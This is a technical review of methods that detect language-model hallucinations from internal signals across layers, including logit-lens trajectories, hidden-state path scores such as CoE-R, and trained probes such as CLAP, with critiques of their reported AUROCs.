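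Jiang and colleagues then trained a support vector machine, a classifier that looks for the boundary with the widest margin between two groups. Its input was the probability of the output token at every layer, so it needed no knowledge of the right answer. The accuracy on a random fifth of the curves was as follows:

| Model | Logit lens | Tuned lens | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B-chat | 83.9% | 85.4% | 87.9% |
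| Llama 2 13B-chat | 84.9% | 84.0% | 87.8% |
| OPT-6.7B | 85.6% | 85.8% | 86.5% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 82.4% | 76.4% | 82.2% |

The 88% is weaker evidence than it looks. Jiang and colleagues do not report what share of the curves came from hallucinations, so it is unclear how well always guessing the same class would have done. They also do not report a result for the output probability alone, although it is the last point of every curve. The random split puts the same prompt templates in both training and test data, so the classifier could have learned which templates tend to produce failures.

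### Opposite readings from two lenses

The two lenses give different results for when a false answer appears. With the logit lens, the false token became visible only in the last two layers, while the correct token in successful runs rose earlier. With the tuned lens, false tokens were noticeable well before layer 20, often from the start, while correct tokens began near zero and rose steeply around layer 20.

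A late change therefore has opposite meanings under the two lenses. A detector that used the logit lens would treat a token's late arrival as a warning sign, while one that used the tuned lens would treat a token that had been present all along as more suspect. Jiang and colleagues explain the difference by proposing that a wrong answer is an early guess, held in a form that the output matrix cannot decode until the end. They propose that correct answers instead pass through a retrieval step at around layer 20 and can be decoded from then on.

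The tuned lens could also produce the early signal by itself, because its trained maps can predict the output from the form of the prompt. For example, "not clear" can easily follow a prompt ending in "It is", but hardly one ending in "in the field of". Word frequency may also contribute. Jiang and colleagues sorted about 200 errors by hand, and only about half named a wrong entity. The others were uncertain or irrelevant replies, which often begin with common words, and the tuned lens ranks common words highly in early layers whatever comes next. An experiment restricted to errors that name a wrong entity would show whether the early signal is still present.

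One could also test this without a lens, by inserting hidden states from a failed run into the matching successful run, layer by layer, and seeing from which layer on the model gives the false answer. Gupta and colleagues used this procedure to check their own lens. Until someone runs this test on paired wordings, "late flip" describes what the logit lens shows in these runs, and may not describe when the false answer becomes fixed.

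### Correct answers that late layers overturn

Late changes of the top token are easier to demonstrate when the prompt is misleading. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) gave 11 models up to 40 labelled examples of a classification task, followed by a new item to label. In one condition all the example labels were correct, and in another every class was given a different class's label. An answer counted as wrong if it differed from the item's true label, even when it followed the pattern in the prompt.

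When each layer's predictions were decoded with the logit lens, accuracy in the early layers was similar with correct and false examples. After a certain layer, accuracy kept rising with correct examples but fell with false ones. This split came at nearly the same layers on almost all of the 14 datasets. In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, it came between layers 13 and 14. In Llama 2 7B with false examples, the prediction at layer 19 was more accurate than the final output on every dataset.

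Halawi and colleagues traced the effect to attention by removing parts of the late layers. With false examples in the prompt, GPT-J's accuracy averaged 37.4%. Removing everything after layer 16 raised it to 47.7%, and removing only the attention modules in those layers raised it to 47.6%. Removing only the feed-forward modules gave 38.0%, so they contributed little to the effect.

An attention module consists of several heads that work in parallel. Halawi and colleagues looked for heads that attend to the labels of earlier examples from the same class as the new item. They used a toy dataset about plants, sports and animals to find the five strongest. Removing these five, about 1% of GPT-J's heads, closed 38.9% of the gap between true and false examples on the 14 real datasets, with little loss when the examples were true.

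This is good causal evidence that late attention can replace a correct answer with a false one, but the effect varies between models. In the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX, removing the late layers raised accuracy only from 45.2% to 46.1% when the prompt contained false examples, and removing just their attention modules lowered it slightly. Halawi and colleagues also found that stopping at the critical layer improved accuracy on most datasets when the examples were correct, so a late change of answer does not prove that the prompt was misleading.

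In other prompts, a late change is the desired result. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) told a 28-layer model not to use a certain word and tracked that word's probability with the logit lens. In successful runs, the probability rose until around layer 25 and then fell as the last layers applied the instruction, whereas in failed runs it kept rising. A detector that treated every late reversal as an error would have flagged the successful runs.

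### Failed retrieval and failed selection

In *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2024) describe two ways a model may get a factual question wrong when it is given no misleading examples. In their account, feed-forward modules in the lower layers first gather facts about the subject, and attention modules in the upper layers then pick out the one the question asks for. If the first step fails, the model never retrieves the answer. If the second step fails, the answer is available, but the model selects something else.

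To distinguish failed selection from failed retrieval, they decoded the feed-forward outputs at the last token of the subject's name. They counted an error as failed selection if the correct answer ranked in the top 1% of the vocabulary at any layer, and as failed retrieval otherwise. The experiment used about 80,000 prompts that stop just before the answer, such as "The capital city of France is". A prediction counted as a hallucination if the model's most probable capitalised token was not the start of the reference answer.

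Failed selection accounted for 77.9% of the errors in Llama 2 7B, 69.8% in Pythia 6.9B and 32.7% in GPT-J. This seems to contradict Jiang and colleagues, who attributed most errors in Llama 2 to failed retrieval, but the two groups used very different criteria. For Llama 2, Yu and colleagues' test requires the correct token to be among the top 320 tokens, or 1% of the vocabulary, at only one of 32 layers. Jiang and colleagues required it to rank first, and they looked at the end of the prompt instead of the subject's name. A correct token can therefore pass Yu and colleagues' test without ever ranking first in the predictions that a late-change detector uses, so most failed selections may involve no change from a correct top token to a false one.

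Yu and colleagues supported the distinction between failed retrieval and failed selection with an intervention. They added random noise to the subject's embedding, kept the cases where this moved the model towards the true answer, and swapped the outputs of individual modules between the noisy and the original runs. Feed-forward modules in the lower layers had the largest effect in cases of failed retrieval, and attention modules in the upper layers had the largest effect in cases of failed selection. However, Jiang and colleagues found that late feed-forward modules did most to suppress the correct token, so the experiments do not agree on which modules are most responsible.

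Errors from failed retrieval were also more stable than errors from failed selection. With noise added, the model still did not prefer the true answer in 86% of trials when retrieval had failed, compared with 45% when selection had failed. The two types differed less clearly in output uncertainty. Yu and colleagues write that the model is less certain when it lacks the knowledge, but the average entropy they report is slightly lower for failed retrieval (4.54) than for failed selection (4.76).

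### Agreement between layers as a measure of confidence

The most direct test of the agreement share has been on reasoning tasks. *Calibrating Reasoning in Language Models with Internal Consistency* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls it internal consistency and computes it at the final answer token, after the model has written out its reasoning. Every question had the answer "True" or "False", and the four datasets covered reading comprehension, coin flips and two kinds of logic puzzle.

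The raw logit lens was too biased to identify late changes reliably. On one set of logic puzzles, the second-to-last layer of Llama 2 7B gave "True" a probability of over 90% whatever the question. Without a correction, almost every "False" answer would have shown a late change. Xie and colleagues therefore rebalanced each layer separately. For each question, they divided the probability of "True" by the combined probability of "True" and "False". They then decoded the layer as "True" only if this value was at or above its median over the whole dataset. If the median is 0.93, a question with 0.91 decodes as "False".

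The correction forces each layer to choose each answer about half the time. It therefore needs a batch of questions with a known balance of answers, and it has no obvious equivalent for open questions, which have thousands of candidate tokens. With only two possible answers, a layer that chose at random would agree with the output half the time, so an agreement share of 0.65 is only modestly above chance.

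Correct answers had higher consistency on average. On one logic puzzle about invented creatures, Mistral 7B reasoned validly to the right answer, which had a consistency of 0.875. In another attempt, it relied on a premise that wasn't in the puzzle and reached a wrong answer with a consistency of 0.656. Written reasoning can improve accuracy, but it lowered consistency overall, so a threshold set on direct answers would flag too many answers reached through written reasoning.

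Xie and colleagues used the score to weight votes. The model answered each question 40 times, and each attempt counted in proportion to its consistency. The table compares average accuracy on the four datasets with that of a single greedy answer, an unweighted vote, and a vote weighted by the gap between the two highest output probabilities:

| Model | Single answer | Unweighted vote | Output-gap vote | Consistency vote |
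|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 60.6% | 61.8% | 62.2% | 62.4% |
| Llama 2 13B | 67.9% | 68.9% | 69.9% | 70.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 71.2% | 74.6% | 74.9% | 76.1% |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 76.8% | 79.6% | 80.1% | 80.6% |

The consistency vote gains 1.8 to 4.9 percentage points over a single answer, but much of that comes from voting itself. It gains 0.6 to 1.7 points over an unweighted vote and only 0.2 to 1.2 over the output-gap vote. When the models instead split each problem into simpler questions, the output gap did slightly better than consistency in three of the four. So most of what the earlier layers contributed in these tests was already available from the output.

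Giving each layer its own weight raised the averages in the table by another 0.5 to 1.4 points. Xie and colleagues fitted the weights on 500 labelled questions per dataset. Weights fitted on one set of logic puzzles worked almost as well on the other datasets. Some layers are evidently more informative than others, so counting them all equally wastes part of the signal.

### Reversals of direction

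A trajectory can also turn back without a change of leader. Li, You and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Decoder Layer Skipping*, claim that such reversals mark the layers where hallucinations arise. They take the change in the decoded distribution at each layer and compare its direction with that of the previous change:

Δ_l = p_l − p_(l−1)

c_l = (Δ_l · Δ_(l−1)) / (‖Δ_l‖ ‖Δ_(l−1)‖)

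The result is a cosine, which is 1 if both changes point the same way and −1 if the second directly reverses the first. In the steady case, the cosine is 0.99 at layer 3 and 1.00 at layer 4. In the late-change case, it is 1.00 at layer 3, where B is still gaining, and −0.78 at layer 4, where A overtakes B.

The cosine does not depend on the size of the changes. Suppose two tokens share all the probability, and the top token's probability goes from 0.88 to 0.90 and then to 0.89. The cosine is −1, the strongest possible warning, although the prediction has barely changed.

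Li and colleagues base their claim on an experiment with Llama 3 8B. They skipped one layer at a time in the upper half of the network and measured accuracy on science and arithmetic questions. Skipping layers with a negative cosine tended to raise accuracy, except for the final layer. They explain this exception by the output matrix's dependence on that layer. The exception is serious for a detector because the latest changes occur in the final layer.

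Li and colleagues compared layers. They did not label individual answers as true or false and check whether the false ones contained more reversals, and they report no AUROC. A layer that usually reverses the previous one could be unnecessary for these tasks without causing any particular false statement.

Their decoding method, DeLask, blends a layer's hidden state with the previous one whenever the cosine falls below a threshold:

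h_l ← α h_l + (1 − α) h_(l−1), with α = 1/(1 + exp(−β c_l))

The best setting was β = 0.01, at which α stays between 0.4975 and 0.5 for every negative cosine. The method therefore averages the two states almost equally, although it was meant to blend them more strongly when the reversal is sharper.

On Llama 3 8B, DeLask raised accuracy on all nine measures, by 0.2 to 2.0 percentage points. On Llama 2 7B, the largest gain was 2.1 points, and one measure fell slightly. Li and colleagues tried several values of the threshold and β on TruthfulQA, which is also one of the test benchmarks, so the gains on it may be somewhat overstated. They did not test whether averaging randomly chosen layers would have helped as much.

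The starting layer mattered far more than the threshold. Starting DeLask at layer 4 instead of layer 16 lowered accuracy on arithmetic problems to 37.2%, compared with 54.9% for the unmodified model. Many reversals in the lower half of the network therefore seem to be part of computing a correct answer.

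## Scores from the path of the hidden states

A detector can avoid lens errors by measuring how the hidden states change from layer to layer instead of decoding them. Each state is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, so the states h_0 to h_L form a path that has a length and changes direction. Several scores use a fixed formula to reduce this path to one number, so they need no labelled answers. Schuster and colleagues' hidden-state saturation was an early measure of this kind. It was a poor indicator of whether a prediction had settled, but movement between layers could still be related to errors.

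### Chain-of-Embedding

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Space Chain-of-Embedding Enables Output-Free LLM Self-Evaluation*, average the hidden states of all the tokens in an answer at each layer and follow this average through the network. If h_l now stands for the average after layer l, each step has a length and an angle:

M_l = ‖h_(l+1) − h_l‖

A_l = arccos[h_l · h_(l+1) / (‖h_l‖ ‖h_(l+1)‖)]

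The angle is the one between the two states as seen from the origin, so it is zero if a layer only makes the vector longer. Wang and colleagues divide each length by M\*, the direct distance from the first state to the last, and each angle by A\*, the direct angle between them. Their first score, CoE-R, subtracts one ratio from the other and averages over the L steps:

CoE-R = (1/L) Σ (M_l/M\* − A_l/A\*)

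A higher score means the answer is more likely to be correct. The lengths always add up to at least M\*, and the angles to at least A\*, so CoE-R compares the excess length with the excess angle.

For example, a path in two dimensions from (1,0) through (1,1) to (0,2) has steps of length 1 and 1.41 and a direct distance of 2.24, so the length ratios add up to 1.08. Both angles are 45° and the direct angle is 90°, so the angle ratios add up to 1. CoE-R is (1.08 − 1)/2 = 0.04. If the path instead goes through (3,1), the steps have lengths of 2.24 and 3.16, and the length ratios add up to 2.41. The angles are now 18° and 72°, which still add up to 90°, so CoE-R is (2.41 − 1)/2 = 0.71. Under this score, the answer whose path has the longer detour counts as more likely to be correct, so more movement between layers doesn't necessarily mean a less reliable answer.

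Wang and colleagues chose these signs after finding that correct answers from Qwen2 7B had longer paths and smaller angles. They explain the longer paths by analogy with people, who tend to reason more deliberately when they get an answer right, but they do not test this explanation.

Their other score, CoE-C, is meant to be less sensitive to a single extreme step. It treats each step as an arrow in a plane, with length M_l and direction A_l, and takes the length of the average arrow:

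CoE-C = (1/L) |Σ M_l exp(i A_l)|

This gives 1.21 for the first path and 2.42 for the second. The pseudocode in the same paper also divides each M_l by M\*, which changes the results to 0.54 and 1.08. Doubling every hidden state doubles the score without this division but leaves it unchanged with the division.

However large the angles are, they lower CoE-C only when they differ from one another. Adding 20° to every A_l would rotate all the arrows together and leave the length of their average unchanged. Wang and colleagues tested the components separately in four models. In three of them, CoE-C's AUROC was within 2.4 points of that of step length alone, while the angles made a larger difference in Llama 2 7B.

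### Results and a partial replication

Wang and colleagues tested both scores on seven Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. The six datasets were GSM8K and MATH for mathematics, CommonsenseQA and TheoremQA for reasoning, MMLU for knowledge, and Belebele for reading comprehension. The models reasoned in writing first, and an answer counted as correct only if it exactly matched the reference. The table gives the average AUROC over the seven models:

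| Score | Mathematics | Reasoning | Knowledge | Reading comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output entropy | 0.661 | 0.552 | 0.549 | 0.590 |
| CoE-R | 0.694 | 0.632 | 0.637 | 0.665 |
| CoE-C | 0.752 | 0.635 | 0.639 | 0.650 |

Across the four areas, CoE-R averages 0.657, CoE-C 0.669 and output entropy 0.588. Entropy was the best of the ten baselines or within 1.3 points of the best in every area, so the path scores clearly outperform the label-free alternatives, but they are still not accurate detectors. On MMLU, the two scores reach only 0.63 and 0.62 in Qwen2 7B, which implies a great deal of overlap between the features of correct and incorrect answers, although Wang and colleagues write that these do not overlap in that model. In the largest Qwen model, output entropy did better than both scores on reading comprehension.

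The fixed signs also failed in one model, Qwen1.5 7B. On mathematics, CoE-R had an AUROC of 0.384, while CoE-C reached 0.772 on the same answers.

The path scores need no training data, which is an advantage on unfamiliar tasks. Wang and colleagues compared them in Llama 3 8B with two classifiers trained to detect factual errors. On TruthfulQA, the better classifier reached 0.835, CoE-R 0.722 and CoE-C 0.747. On GSM8K, MATH and TheoremQA, the classifiers reached between 0.44 and 0.51, and the path scores between 0.60 and 0.75. However, there was little reason to expect classifiers trained on factual errors to work on mathematics.

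Ding, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *D2HScore*, ran both scores again as baselines for a method of their own. Three of their combinations of model and dataset allow a direct comparison:

| Model and dataset | CoE-R, original | CoE-R, re-run | CoE-C, original | CoE-C, re-run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, MMLU | 0.628 | 0.624 | 0.591 | 0.566 |
| Llama 2 7B, Belebele | 0.607 | 0.601 | 0.555 | 0.426 |
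| Qwen1.5 7B, MMLU | 0.495 | 0.487 | 0.621 | 0.646 |

CoE-R's results replicate well, including its failure in Qwen1.5 7B, where it also scored below chance on GSM8K, at 0.431. CoE-C dropped from slightly above chance to below it on one dataset, although Wang and colleagues introduced it as the more robust score. The two papers' results for Qwen1.5 7B on Belebele may come from the same run, because they agree to within 0.01 points on a 100-point scale for both scores and three baselines, so the table leaves them out.

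### Similarity to the final state

Bu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Free Uncertainty Quantification via Hidden State Dynamics in Language Models*, compare every layer with the last one, as D_l does for decoded predictions. They started with the KL divergence between each layer's decoded distribution and the output, but found the curves for individual tokens too irregular. They blamed the mismatch between intermediate states and the output matrix, and rejected a trained lens because of the extra computation. Their replacement is the cosine similarity between each hidden state and the final one:

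s_l = h_l · h_L / (‖h_l‖ ‖h_L‖)

For each token, they smooth this curve and search from layer 10 onwards for the inflection point, τ, where it bends most sharply. Two scores then describe the curve before and after that point:

stability = 1 − variance of s_1, …, s_τ

convergence = (1/(L − τ)) Σ (s_l − s_(l−1)), for l from τ + 1 to L

Both are supposed to be high when the model is confident. Bu and colleagues add them with equal weights, then combine the results across tokens using the attention weights of one head in the last layer. They choose this head because it spreads its attention widely.

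The intermediate terms in the convergence score's formula cancel, and s_L is always 1, so the score equals (1 − s_τ)/(L − τ). It depends only on the inflection point τ and how similar the hidden state at τ is to the final one. A smooth rise after τ and an erratic one give the same score, although Bu and colleagues intended it to detect hesitant convergence.

The score can also be high when the similarity changes late. Suppose a token in a 32-layer model has a similarity of 0.4 at every layer up to 30, the inflection point, and then reaches 1. Stability is 1 and convergence is 0.6/2 = 0.30, so the combined score is 0.65. Suppose a second token's similarity rises evenly from 0 to 0.8 over the first 12 layers and then slowly approaches 1. Stability is 0.94 and convergence is 0.2/20 = 0.01, so the combined score is 0.47. The first token looks more reliable, even though Bu and colleagues based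 the method on the observation that confident predictions emerge early.

They nevertheless report good results, with AUROCs from 0.623 to 0.837 across six Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and four question-answering datasets. They judged answers by their overlap with the reference. The highest AUROC came from Llama 8B on Natural Questions, where semantic entropy scored 0.751 and the best baseline 0.775.

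It is unclear what produces these results. For Llama 8B on Natural Questions, replacing the attention weights with a plain average over tokens lowers the AUROC from 0.837 to 0.685, which means that much of the performance depends on how the tokens are weighted. For Qwen 7B on NewsQA, stability alone has an AUROC of 0.448 and convergence alone 0.504, but together they reach 0.743. If the two scores had a joint normal distribution, their sum could not do noticeably better than chance, however they were correlated. So either the scores are related in an unusual way, or the tests differed in some way that the paper does not describe.

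### Drift, dispersion and the number of directions

D2HScore combines the length of the path with the spread of the tokens within each layer. Its drift score follows k_l, the average state of the tokens that receive the most attention, and its dispersion score measures how far the T tokens of an answer lie from their average, c_l:

drift = (1/(L − 1)) Σ ‖k_(l+1) − k_l‖

dispersion = (1/(LT)) Σ Σ ‖h_l,t − c_l‖

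Here h_l,t is the state of token t after layer l. Ding and colleagues rescale both scores to between 0 and 1 and average them. They treat a low result as a sign of hallucination because they expect a faithful answer to contain more varied information and develop more across layers. Unlike CoE-R, drift uses raw distances, so it also depends on the magnitudes of the state vectors.

In Ding and colleagues' main tests, the AUROC ranged from 0.602 to 0.985. The two results above 0.9 both came from a Llama model trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, where output entropy alone scored 0.888 and 0.933. They limited answers to 1,024 tokens, which is short for a reasoning model. Some answers may have counted as wrong only because they reached this limit, and a detector could recognise those answers without detecting any falsehood.

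Raimondi, Evangelista and colleagues (2026), in *D-Score*, also measure spread, but they treat more of it as a sign of hallucination. They place the hidden states of all tokens at one layer side by side in a matrix and compute its singular values, σ_1 ≥ σ_2 ≥ …, which show how strongly the states extend in each of several perpendicular directions. The score counts the directions that are not much weaker than the strongest:

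D = number of i with σ_1/σ_i ≤ τ

Here τ is a chosen tolerance. With singular values of 100, 60 and 5 and τ = 10, D is 2. The hidden-state trajectory that Raimondi and colleagues describe runs from token to token at a fixed layer, so it does not measure change across layers. They hypothesize that a false claim activates additional directions when it conflicts with information encoded in the model.

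On two datasets of annotated texts, the D-Score's AUROC ranged from 0.573 to 0.670 in three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. These figures use the best layer for each model, so they are probably somewhat too high. When Raimondi and colleagues kept only the false texts that the model called hallucinated when asked, the AUROC rose from 0.670 to 0.725 in Llama 3 8B, which fits their hypothesis, but barely changed in Llama 2 7B. They acknowledge that long or varied texts can also raise the score.

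### Conflicting assumptions about errors

These scores make different assumptions about what a wrong answer looks like:

| Measure | Sign of an error |
|---|---|
| CoE-R, length part | Short path relative to the direct distance |
| CoE-R, angle part | Large angles relative to the direct angle |
| Stability | Similarity to the final state varies before the inflection point |
| Convergence | Similarity rises slowly after the inflection point |
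| Drift | Short steps between layers |
| Dispersion | Tokens lie close together |
| D-Score | Tokens extend in many directions |

High dispersion and a low D-Score can both indicate a correct answer, because tokens that vary widely along a single direction have both. The results for the two measures are therefore less contradictory than they seem. The experiments also differ, since Ding and colleagues used answers that the models generated, while Raimondi and colleagues used existing texts.

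The conflict over movement is harder to resolve. *Tracing the Traces* (2025) measured how far hidden states move as a model writes out its reasoning, and found that they often move further when the answer is wrong. This is movement along the text, which can be large even when movement across layers is small. Still, the finding rules out any general rule that more movement means a better answer. There is a similar disagreement about decoded predictions. *Integrated and Cross-Architecture Interpretation of LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a measure that counts late settling as deeper computation instead of a sign of error, but notes that it selects too many tokens to be informative by itself.

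CoE-R's result in Qwen1.5 7B shows that anyone who uses such a score on a new model needs a few labelled answers to check whether a higher score indicates hallucination or correctness. The same is true of raw divergence. Detectors trained on the same displacements learn the direction from their labels.

### Objections to cosine similarity across layers

Two hidden states can have a high cosine similarity even if they have little relevant information in common. If vectors with 4,096 coordinates pointed in random directions, about 95% of the cosines between them would lie within 0.03 of zero. *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (2024) found far higher average similarities in transformers. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) traced the similarity between tokens to a few coordinates that dominate the calculation.

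This can distort a score, because the cosine can stay high even when the relevant part of the state reverses completely. Suppose two states share a component of length 10, and each also has a component of length 3, perpendicular to the shared one, that carries the relevant information. The cosine between the states is 1 if the smaller components are identical, 100/109 = 0.92 if they are perpendicular to each other, and 91/109 = 0.83 if they are opposite.

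Another problem is that the angle by which each layer turns the hidden state may shrink only because the vector has become longer. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) points out that the size of the residual stream should increase with depth because each layer adds to it. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) concludes that later layers therefore need ever larger updates to turn the state by the same angle.

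A simple calculation shows how large this effect can be. Suppose every layer adds an update of the same length at right angles to all previous ones, and ignore the starting embedding. Then

cos(h_l, h_L) = √(l/L)

If each layer of a 32-layer model adds a step of the same length that is unrelated to what came before, the similarity to the final state is 0.50 at layer 8, 0.71 at layer 16 and 0.98 at layer 31. The similarity would also rise steadily to 1 if the model were converging on an answer. The angle between neighbouring states falls from 45° after the first layer to about 10° at the end, so the early layers contribute most to the angle part of CoE-R, even though all steps are equally long.

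In *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026) use perpendicular updates of this kind as a reference for real models. Their measure summarises how quickly the similarity between layers declines with distance, and it was lower than the reference in 15 of 16 models. They attribute most of the gap to correlated updates rather than unused layers. All 16 models were below the reference after either giving every token's vector the same length or removing the strongest shared direction. Similarity between layers is therefore more than a by-product of a large shared component, but this result does not show whether it differs between true and false answers.

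A cosine-based detector can still be useful despite these objections, because a distortion can change the ranking of answers only if it varies between them. In the example above, increasing the shared component from 10 to 12 raises the cosine from 0.92 to 0.94, although the relevant components are still unrelated. If the shared component changes with an answer's length or format, the score will partly measure those properties.

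Neither Wang and colleagues nor Bu and colleagues subtract the average state at each layer in their formulas. Subtracting averages computed from separate text would remove the constant part of the shared component. If a detector's AUROC then fell to chance, its signal would have come mainly from that component. Comparing the detector with a baseline that uses only the length of the state vectors would show whether the angles improve detection.

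## Classifiers trained on whole hidden-state trajectories

A classifier trained on labelled answers learns whether high or low values indicate hallucination, so this doesn't have to be specified in advance, but a whole trajectory gives it a very large number of inputs. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers and 4,096 coordinates per hidden state, so one token yields 131,072 numbers and a twenty-token answer yields about 2.6 million. Most question-answering datasets have a few hundred to ten thousand labelled questions. A linear classifier with more inputs than training examples can almost always separate those examples perfectly, even if their labels are random, so a perfect fit to the training data is not evidence that it can detect hallucinations in new answers.

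Answers also vary in length, while most classifiers need inputs of a fixed size. Most detectors therefore compress the trajectory first, which loses information. Earlier detectors such as LLM Factoscope and HalluShift combined several kinds of hand-picked internal measurements. TriLens, by Yang and colleagues, keeps three entropies per layer. Others keep anything from one number per layer to every update at every token.

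### One number per layer

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *ICR Probe*, compare the direction in which a layer moves a token's state with the tokens that the layer attends to. Let Δ_i be the layer's update to token i, and h_j the state of a token j in the context. The length of the update in the direction of h_j is

p_ij = Δ_i · h_j / ‖h_j‖

A softmax over j turns these lengths into a distribution over the context tokens. The layer's attention scores, averaged over its heads, give a second distribution. The ICR score is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two, computed over the tokens that receive the most attention. If both distributions are (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), the score is 0. If the first changes to (0.1, 0.2, 0.7) and the second stays the same, the score is 0.25.

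Zhang and colleagues interpret a low score as a sign that the attention module supplied most of the update, and a high score as a sign that the feed-forward module added stored knowledge. This interpretation is loose, because an attention module transforms the context states before adding them, so its output may not point towards the tokens it attends to. The formula also doesn't divide by the length of Δ_i, so the score can change with the update's length even if its direction stays the same.

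Zhang and colleagues compress the trajectory by averaging the score over all tokens, which leaves 32 numbers for Llama 3 8B. They then train a neural network with fewer than 16,000 parameters on these numbers, with one label per answer. They tested it on HaluEval, SQuAD, HotpotQA and TriviaQA with Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B, and its AUROC ranged from 0.73 to 0.84. It beat the single-layer probe SAPLMA in 10 of the 12 combinations of dataset and model, by 0.017 to 0.097. SAPLMA did better on TriviaQA with Qwen2.5 (0.82 against 0.77) and Llama 3 (0.77 against 0.73).

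How much the detector gains from following the score across layers is less clear. On HaluEval, the full probe reached an AUROC of 0.80 in Qwen2.5, and the score at layer 11 alone reached 0.77, apparently in the same model. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the attention scores in Gemma 2 with a uniform distribution, the AUROC fell by only 3 to 6 points. Most of the signal therefore comes from how evenly an update spreads over the context states, and the comparison with attention adds less. Removing the early, middle or late layers lowered the AUROC on every dataset, but never below 0.71.

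When trained on one dataset and tested on another, the probe lost 8.6% of its AUROC on average, compared with 10.2% for SAPLMA. Averaging over tokens probably limits the probe's accuracy and transfer. Zhang and colleagues also used the trained probe to estimate the probability that each individual token is correct. In the false answer "The Vietnam War draft", it gave "Vietnam" a probability of 0.19 but "The" 0.98. In a correct answer, it gave a blank space only 0.06.

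### Layers as a sequence

*Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection* (Suresh, Aljundi and colleagues, 2025) introduces CLAP, a detector that uses the full vector from every layer, but only at the last token of the answer. CLAP first shrinks each layer's vector to 128 numbers with a trained matrix. It then treats the shortened vectors like words in a sentence and passes them through one or two small transformer layers, together with an extra vector that collects information from all of them. A linear classifier turns this extra vector into a risk score. Attention lets CLAP weight the layers differently for each answer.

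The models generated all the answers. For TriviaQA and Natural Questions, Suresh and colleagues labelled an answer as a hallucination if its word overlap with the reference answer (ROUGE-1) was below 0.3. For StrategyQA, they compared the final "yes" or "no" with the reference. Refusals counted as hallucinations but were rare on TriviaQA and Natural Questions. The table gives the AUROC for answers generated with greedy decoding, averaged over the datasets. The middle column gives the better score of a linear and a non-linear probe on the last layer.

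| Model | Output entropy | Last-layer probe | CLAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 0.690 | 0.777 | 0.781 |
| Alpaca 7B | 0.786 | 0.858 | 0.866 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.804 | 0.884 | 0.885 |
| Gemma 2B | 0.628 | 0.712 | 0.727 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.697 | 0.665 | 0.681 |

CLAP beat the last-layer probes in all five models, but by at most 1.6 points. In Llama 3.1 8B, the newest model, output entropy did better than CLAP. Training on ten extra sampled answers per question (eight on StrategyQA) helped somewhat. When the test answers were also sampled, CLAP beat the better last-layer probe by up to 2.0 points in four models and tied with it in Vicuna.

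Suresh and colleagues also tested whether CLAP's attention mechanism improves detection. For Llama 7B, they shrank each layer's state, joined the results into one long vector and trained a linear classifier on it. This classifier scored 0.827 on TriviaQA and 0.870 on Natural Questions, against 0.820 and 0.866 for the two-layer version of CLAP. Keeping only the largest value of each coordinate across layers lowered the scores to 0.774 and 0.829, so having all the layers available helps. But on data like the training data, modelling the layers as a sequence had no advantage over joining them into one vector.

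On unfamiliar data, all these detectors did little better than chance, which is an AUROC of 0.5. After training on TriviaQA, CLAP had an AUROC of 0.574 on questions about which country a city is in, and the joined vector reached up to 0.575. After training on Natural Questions, the figures were 0.558 and up to 0.544, with standard deviations of up to 0.026. Across twenty pairs of training and test datasets, CLAP's AUROC ranged from 1.6% lower to 3.6% higher, depending on the model, than that of a probe on the layer that did best on validation data.

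A modestly accurate detector can still be useful if it is used only to decide when to generate a new answer. Suresh and colleagues checked the model's ordinary answers with CLAP and used DoLa to replace only those it flagged. This raised the average share of correct answers from 42.1% to 53.8%, compared with 49.1% when DoLa produced every answer. Using DoLa selectively worked better because it replaces some correct answers with wrong ones. When the system declined to answer if CLAP flagged the second attempt too, 65.7% of the remaining answers were correct, but it declined 27% of the questions.

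### Differences between layers

A hidden state contains a lot of information about the words in an answer, and a classifier can learn to associate certain words with errors. Damirchi, Meza De la Jara and colleagues (2026), in *Truth as a Trajectory*, try to prevent this by using only the updates:

d_l = h_(l+1) − h_l

They first tried fixed formulas, including the length of each update, the change in length from one update to the next, and the angle between successive updates. Length worked best, but no formula matched the model's own accuracy on every dataset. They then trained an LSTM, a network that reads a sequence one vector at a time while updating an internal memory. It reads the first token's updates from the bottom layer to the top, then the second token's, and so on, so a fifty-token text in a 32-layer model gives 1,600 steps. The LSTM reuses the same 4.8 million parameters at each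 step, so it doesn't need a separate weight for every input.

Subtracting consecutive hidden states makes word-level cues harder to use but can't eliminate them. An LSTM can accumulate its inputs, and the updates up to layer l add up to h_l − h_0, so the LSTM could in principle recover every state except for the contribution of the starting vector, h_0. Each update also depends on the word, because the layer computes it from the current state.

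Damirchi and colleagues trained the LSTM on multiple-choice datasets, labelling the correct option valid and the others invalid, and tested it on datasets it had not seen. For each of the eight training datasets, the LSTM's average accuracy on the unseen datasets was 0.8 to 11.7 percentage points higher than that of a probe on the middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B. On the training dataset itself, the probe did better in three of the eight cases.

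The LSTM scored higher on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, after training on the science questions of ARC-Challenge (96.9%) than after training on BoolQ itself (85.1%), which is hard to explain. Some accidental property of the format may have helped it. This single result considerably raises the average for ARC-Challenge.

Using updates instead of states had no consistent advantage either. When trained on ARC-Challenge, the same LSTM averaged 83.6% on unseen datasets with the states and 79.3% with the updates. When it was trained on the easier ARC questions, the two were nearly equal. When it was trained on OpenBookQA, the updates did better, with 76.8% against 69.9%. Damirchi and colleagues suggest that the states led the LSTM to rely on the context supplied with the OpenBookQA questions.

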